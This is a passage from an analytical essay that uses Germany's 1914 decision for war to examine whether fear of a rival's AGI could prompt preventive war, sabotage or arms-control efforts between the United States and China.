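The worked example of bargaining illustrates the difference in scale. The whole dispute was worth 10, and a state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.55 to 0.35 in a year. Under Powell's more generous assumption about what a rising rival could leave it, the state had to fight only if its own cost of war, *c*, plus nine tenths of its rival's, *r*, came to less than 1.35. If a rival's AGI cut the chance to 0.05 instead, the rival could credibly leave the state no more than 0.5 + *r* from next year on. The rival's best offer today would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + *r*), or 1.45 + 0.9*r*, while war now would still be worth 5.5 − *c*. The state would fight if *c* + 0.9*r* were less than 4.05.

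If both sides would suffer equal losses from war, the smaller fall in power leads to war only when each side's losses are below about 0.7. The larger fall leads to war only when they are below about 2.1, a fifth of the value of the whole dispute. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would therefore accept much greater losses from war than Germany had reason to.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.55 to 0.05 is spread over five equal yearly steps, the state has to fight in the first year only if *c* + 0.9*r* is less than 0.045. If the two sides' costs are equal, each must be less than about a fortieth of the stake's value. Mueller expects a country to need more than a few years to bring AGI into its economy, its army and its government's decisions. If he is right, even a very large shift would come slowly enough to leave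 room for bargains. Burdette and Demelash's finding about rapid change is consistent with this result.

Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the leading country would need to be safe from any unacceptable retaliation. Fearon argues that an AGI might design a new weapon, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and overcome disagreements between organisations before an army could use it. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. They also think any temporary leader would hesitate to exploit its lead because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last.

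Russia's growth before 1914 was better established but much less dangerous than the advantage some people expect from AGI. Germans had seen Russia's new recruits and railways, though they overestimated the danger these posed. Nobody has seen the decisive strategic advantage that AGI might bring. A leader who considered that advantage certain would have a stronger preventive motive than Bethmann Hollweg had, while one who thought it a remote possibility might have a weaker one. Theory does not determine whether the size of the feared loss or the doubt about it will matter more.

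### Means short of a general war

Germany could not act against Russia's railways without starting a European war, because its only war plan began with an attack on France. The government could encourage Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and hope that the fighting stayed local, but if Russia joined in, Germany would have to either back down or carry out the whole plan.

A state that wanted to delay a rival's AI programme would have options smaller than a general war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes building deterrence on them. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would make an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They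 think this situation is already the default and that governments should make it more stable. They also want to control the spread of advanced chips and other AI capabilities.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and says how likely he thinks each is, given the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
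2. China will then use sabotage or force, enough to delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of Delaney's three claims gives about 25 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because he treats the claims as largely independent but also says that China would be less willing to act if it expected strong American retaliation. The estimate is still informative because it shows how he can consider each claim more likely than not and yet conclude that the threat of sabotage will probably not restrain the race.

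His objections to the second claim are the most relevant to 1914. China may fear escalation and expect to catch up without using force. Red lines are also unclear because AI improves gradually, and the United States could expand its projects in steps so small that none would seem worth a crisis. Delaney answers that an unclear line can still deter, and that a country that began with mild measures would show its rival where the line was. Russia tried something like this in July 1914. It warned Germany in words, then took preliminary military measures, then mobilised against Austria-Hungary. Jagow had expected bluster and discounted the warnings, and by the time the partial mobilisation shook the Chancellor's confidence, there was hardly any time left to negotiate. Delaney thinks Washington might make a similar mistake, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

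*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) critically examined the proposal soon after it appeared. Mueller's later essay cites this commentary in explaining why an exact tit-for-tat response might fail to deter. A state that was losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects if its rival lost better ones, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The punishment would therefore have to be greater than the original damage, and a threat of such punishment is harder to believe. Secret attacks are even harder to deter by threats, because the attacker may hope to go unidentified.

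Other critics want to reduce the reasons for attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course the race takes. If an attack on AI projects would achieve little, a rival has less reason to attempt one. Germany's plans in 1914 for new fortresses in the east were a similar measure, but they came too late to affect the decision for war. A reply to critics, published by AI Frontiers in September 2025, still calls deterrence the best option available.

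Limited means could make a preventive attack more likely than it was in 1914, because a government would have options between doing nothing and launching an invasion like Germany's of Belgium. But a limited attack would involve a gamble much like localisation. According to the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, which Clark quotes, leaders may take the risk if they fear an irrevocable shift and believe that they can use force "while avoiding escalation to a general war". Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Austria-Hungary could do almost exactly this, but he misjudged Russia and then how long Britain would take to make up its mind.

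A simple calculation shows how accurate such a belief would have to be. Suppose that delaying a rival's AGI is worth 5 to a state, that sabotage has an even chance of succeeding, and that a nuclear war would be a loss of 100. The expected gain from sabotage is 2.5, so it makes sense only if the chance of escalation is below 2.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones a leader would still have to judge the chance of escalation carefully. When German leaders met on 5 July 1914, they generally thought that Russia would not intervene. None of them could have distinguished a 2 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one, and the true risk was far higher than either.

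### Nuclear weapons

The largest difference between 1914 and now is nuclear weapons, the main subject of Fearon's essay in Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from what he calls the nuclear revolution. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a state with a weaker army was in danger. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle, so even a much stronger country cannot safely invade it if its weapons would survive a first attack.

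His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States. Before 1945 a state like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite American superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers, and economic growth from AGI would not change that. The same is true of a state that fears falling behind in AI, provided that it has nuclear weapons. A state without them, or one that relied on an ally's, would be much closer to Germany's position.

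AGI could undo this only if it let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at once, and thousands of things would have to work together the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. A perfect defence would be harder still, because the other side could add more missiles or choose another means of delivery. Fearon finds it hard to see how even a very capable AGI could calculate such an attack's chance of success, and he doubts that leaders would try one without knowing it.

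In the bargaining example, the rising state could push its rival down to whatever the rival would get by fighting, so each loss of military strength worsened the peace terms the rival could expect. A secure nuclear force limits this process, at least on matters that the weaker state considers vital. If Germany could have destroyed Moscow with nuclear weapons, six more Russian corps would have mattered very little. Fearon compares an old-fashioned war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its army is weaker.

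Not everyone thinks this would be enough. The editors of Kreps and colleagues, following Mueller's argument about beliefs, warn that fear of a disarming attack could drive a government to preventive action even if such an attack were technically impossible. Patell and Guest think a government that saw AGI as a threat to its country's existence might accept the risk of nuclear war. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that in a race one side wins completely, leaders would consider the loss of sovereignty worse than war, so mutual destruction would no longer deter them.

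The German evidence gives the pessimists some support, because fear of a catastrophe did not deter Moltke. But Moltke was talking about a war that Germany might win, and he had a plan for it, however doubtful. Leaders have no such plan for winning a nuclear exchange, which could be over before anyone had time to hope that the next battle would go better. To risk one, they would need to be much more desperate than Moltke and much surer that their country faced extinction anyway.

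Fearon is more worried about a crisis that starts over something other than AI. Better AI might make each side afraid that the other would strike first, and both might hurry, or they might build more weapons and loosen their controls to feel safe. He expects advanced AI to matter more in fights over territory that neither side considers vital, and he lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places that nuclear powers have had intense conflicts over, or might. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry for ordinary military reasons. Both points resemble 1914, when Germany feared Russian railways but the war began over Serbia. Few people outside Berlin would have guessed on 28 June that a Russian loan in Paris was connected to the coming war.

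### What rivals could promise each other

Russia in 1914 could not credibly promise not to use its future strength, and the leading country in an AGI race would have the same difficulty. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade others that it would not trample them if it got the chance, and they identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that breaking an agreement might badly hurt a country today but do it little harm once it has become vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or may change their minds once great power is within reach, so a trustworthy president is little guarantee.

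Some of the usual ways of making a promise credible would work badly here. A government can promise something publicly so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary for the country's benefit, and other countries' opinion would matter less to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think actions that made trampling very difficult or impossible would be more convincing, though many of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist.

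They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure. A foreign government may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would misuse it. It may also think the advantage would be temporary, so that a promise need last only until the situation changes. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war. Germany and Russia had room for something similar. War with a stronger Russia in 1917 was no more certain than many of today's predictions about AGI. Bethmann Hollweg still hoped for an understanding with Russia as late as 20 July, but he preferred to frighten it first.

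Checking an agreement would be harder now than in 1914. In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and an inspection strict enough to tell the difference would expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military systems visibly distinct from civilian ones. Brundage is more hopeful about verifying the most advanced systems, because they need many specialized chips and each chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could try to account for what a country's chips were doing until little computing power was left unexplained. He warns that earlier arms agreements took years of negotiation and research.

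Railway-building was much easier to watch than AI development is, but this did not produce an agreement in 1914. Russia had no reason to slow down, since the railways existed to protect France from Germany's war plan. A limit on AI would have a similar weakness if either government thought its own progress kept it safe from the other. Mueller describes a similar trade-off, in which a country can reassure a rival by leaving its AI projects open to attack or deter an attack by protecting them, but cannot fully do both.

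Germany and Russia do not seem to have used one source of common interest, a shared danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or systems that do not do what their makers intend, could create conditions for cooperation. Fearon thinks the United States and China might cooperate to keep AI from helping small groups build biological or chemical weapons, as the Americans and Soviets came to cooperate against the spread of nuclear arms. In 1914 a great war threatened every monarchy in eastern Europe, and Bethmann Hollweg said in June that it would topple thrones. This danger gave the rulers a reason to avoid war but led to no joint policy, so a common interest evidently needs some institution to act on it.

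In September 2026 the United States and China took a first step towards one. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations, and the exchanges were candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Mueller had recommended such a dialogue a year earlier to make the existing situation a little more tolerable to both countries.

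By 10 November the plans were more specific but still modest. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Trump had told the audience at the September meeting he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

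Bessent described the purpose as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A channel for that could have been useful in July 1914, when Berlin took Russian warnings for bluster and Grey waited until the 29th to say plainly that Britain would probably fight. Today it could stop one government from mistaking an accident in the other's AI systems for an attack. It would do much less about a fear like Bethmann Hollweg's, which was about what Russia would be able to demand in 1917 rather than what it was doing that week. Nothing Bessent described would limit how capable either country's AI becomes, or commit either country to restraint if it reaches AGI first.
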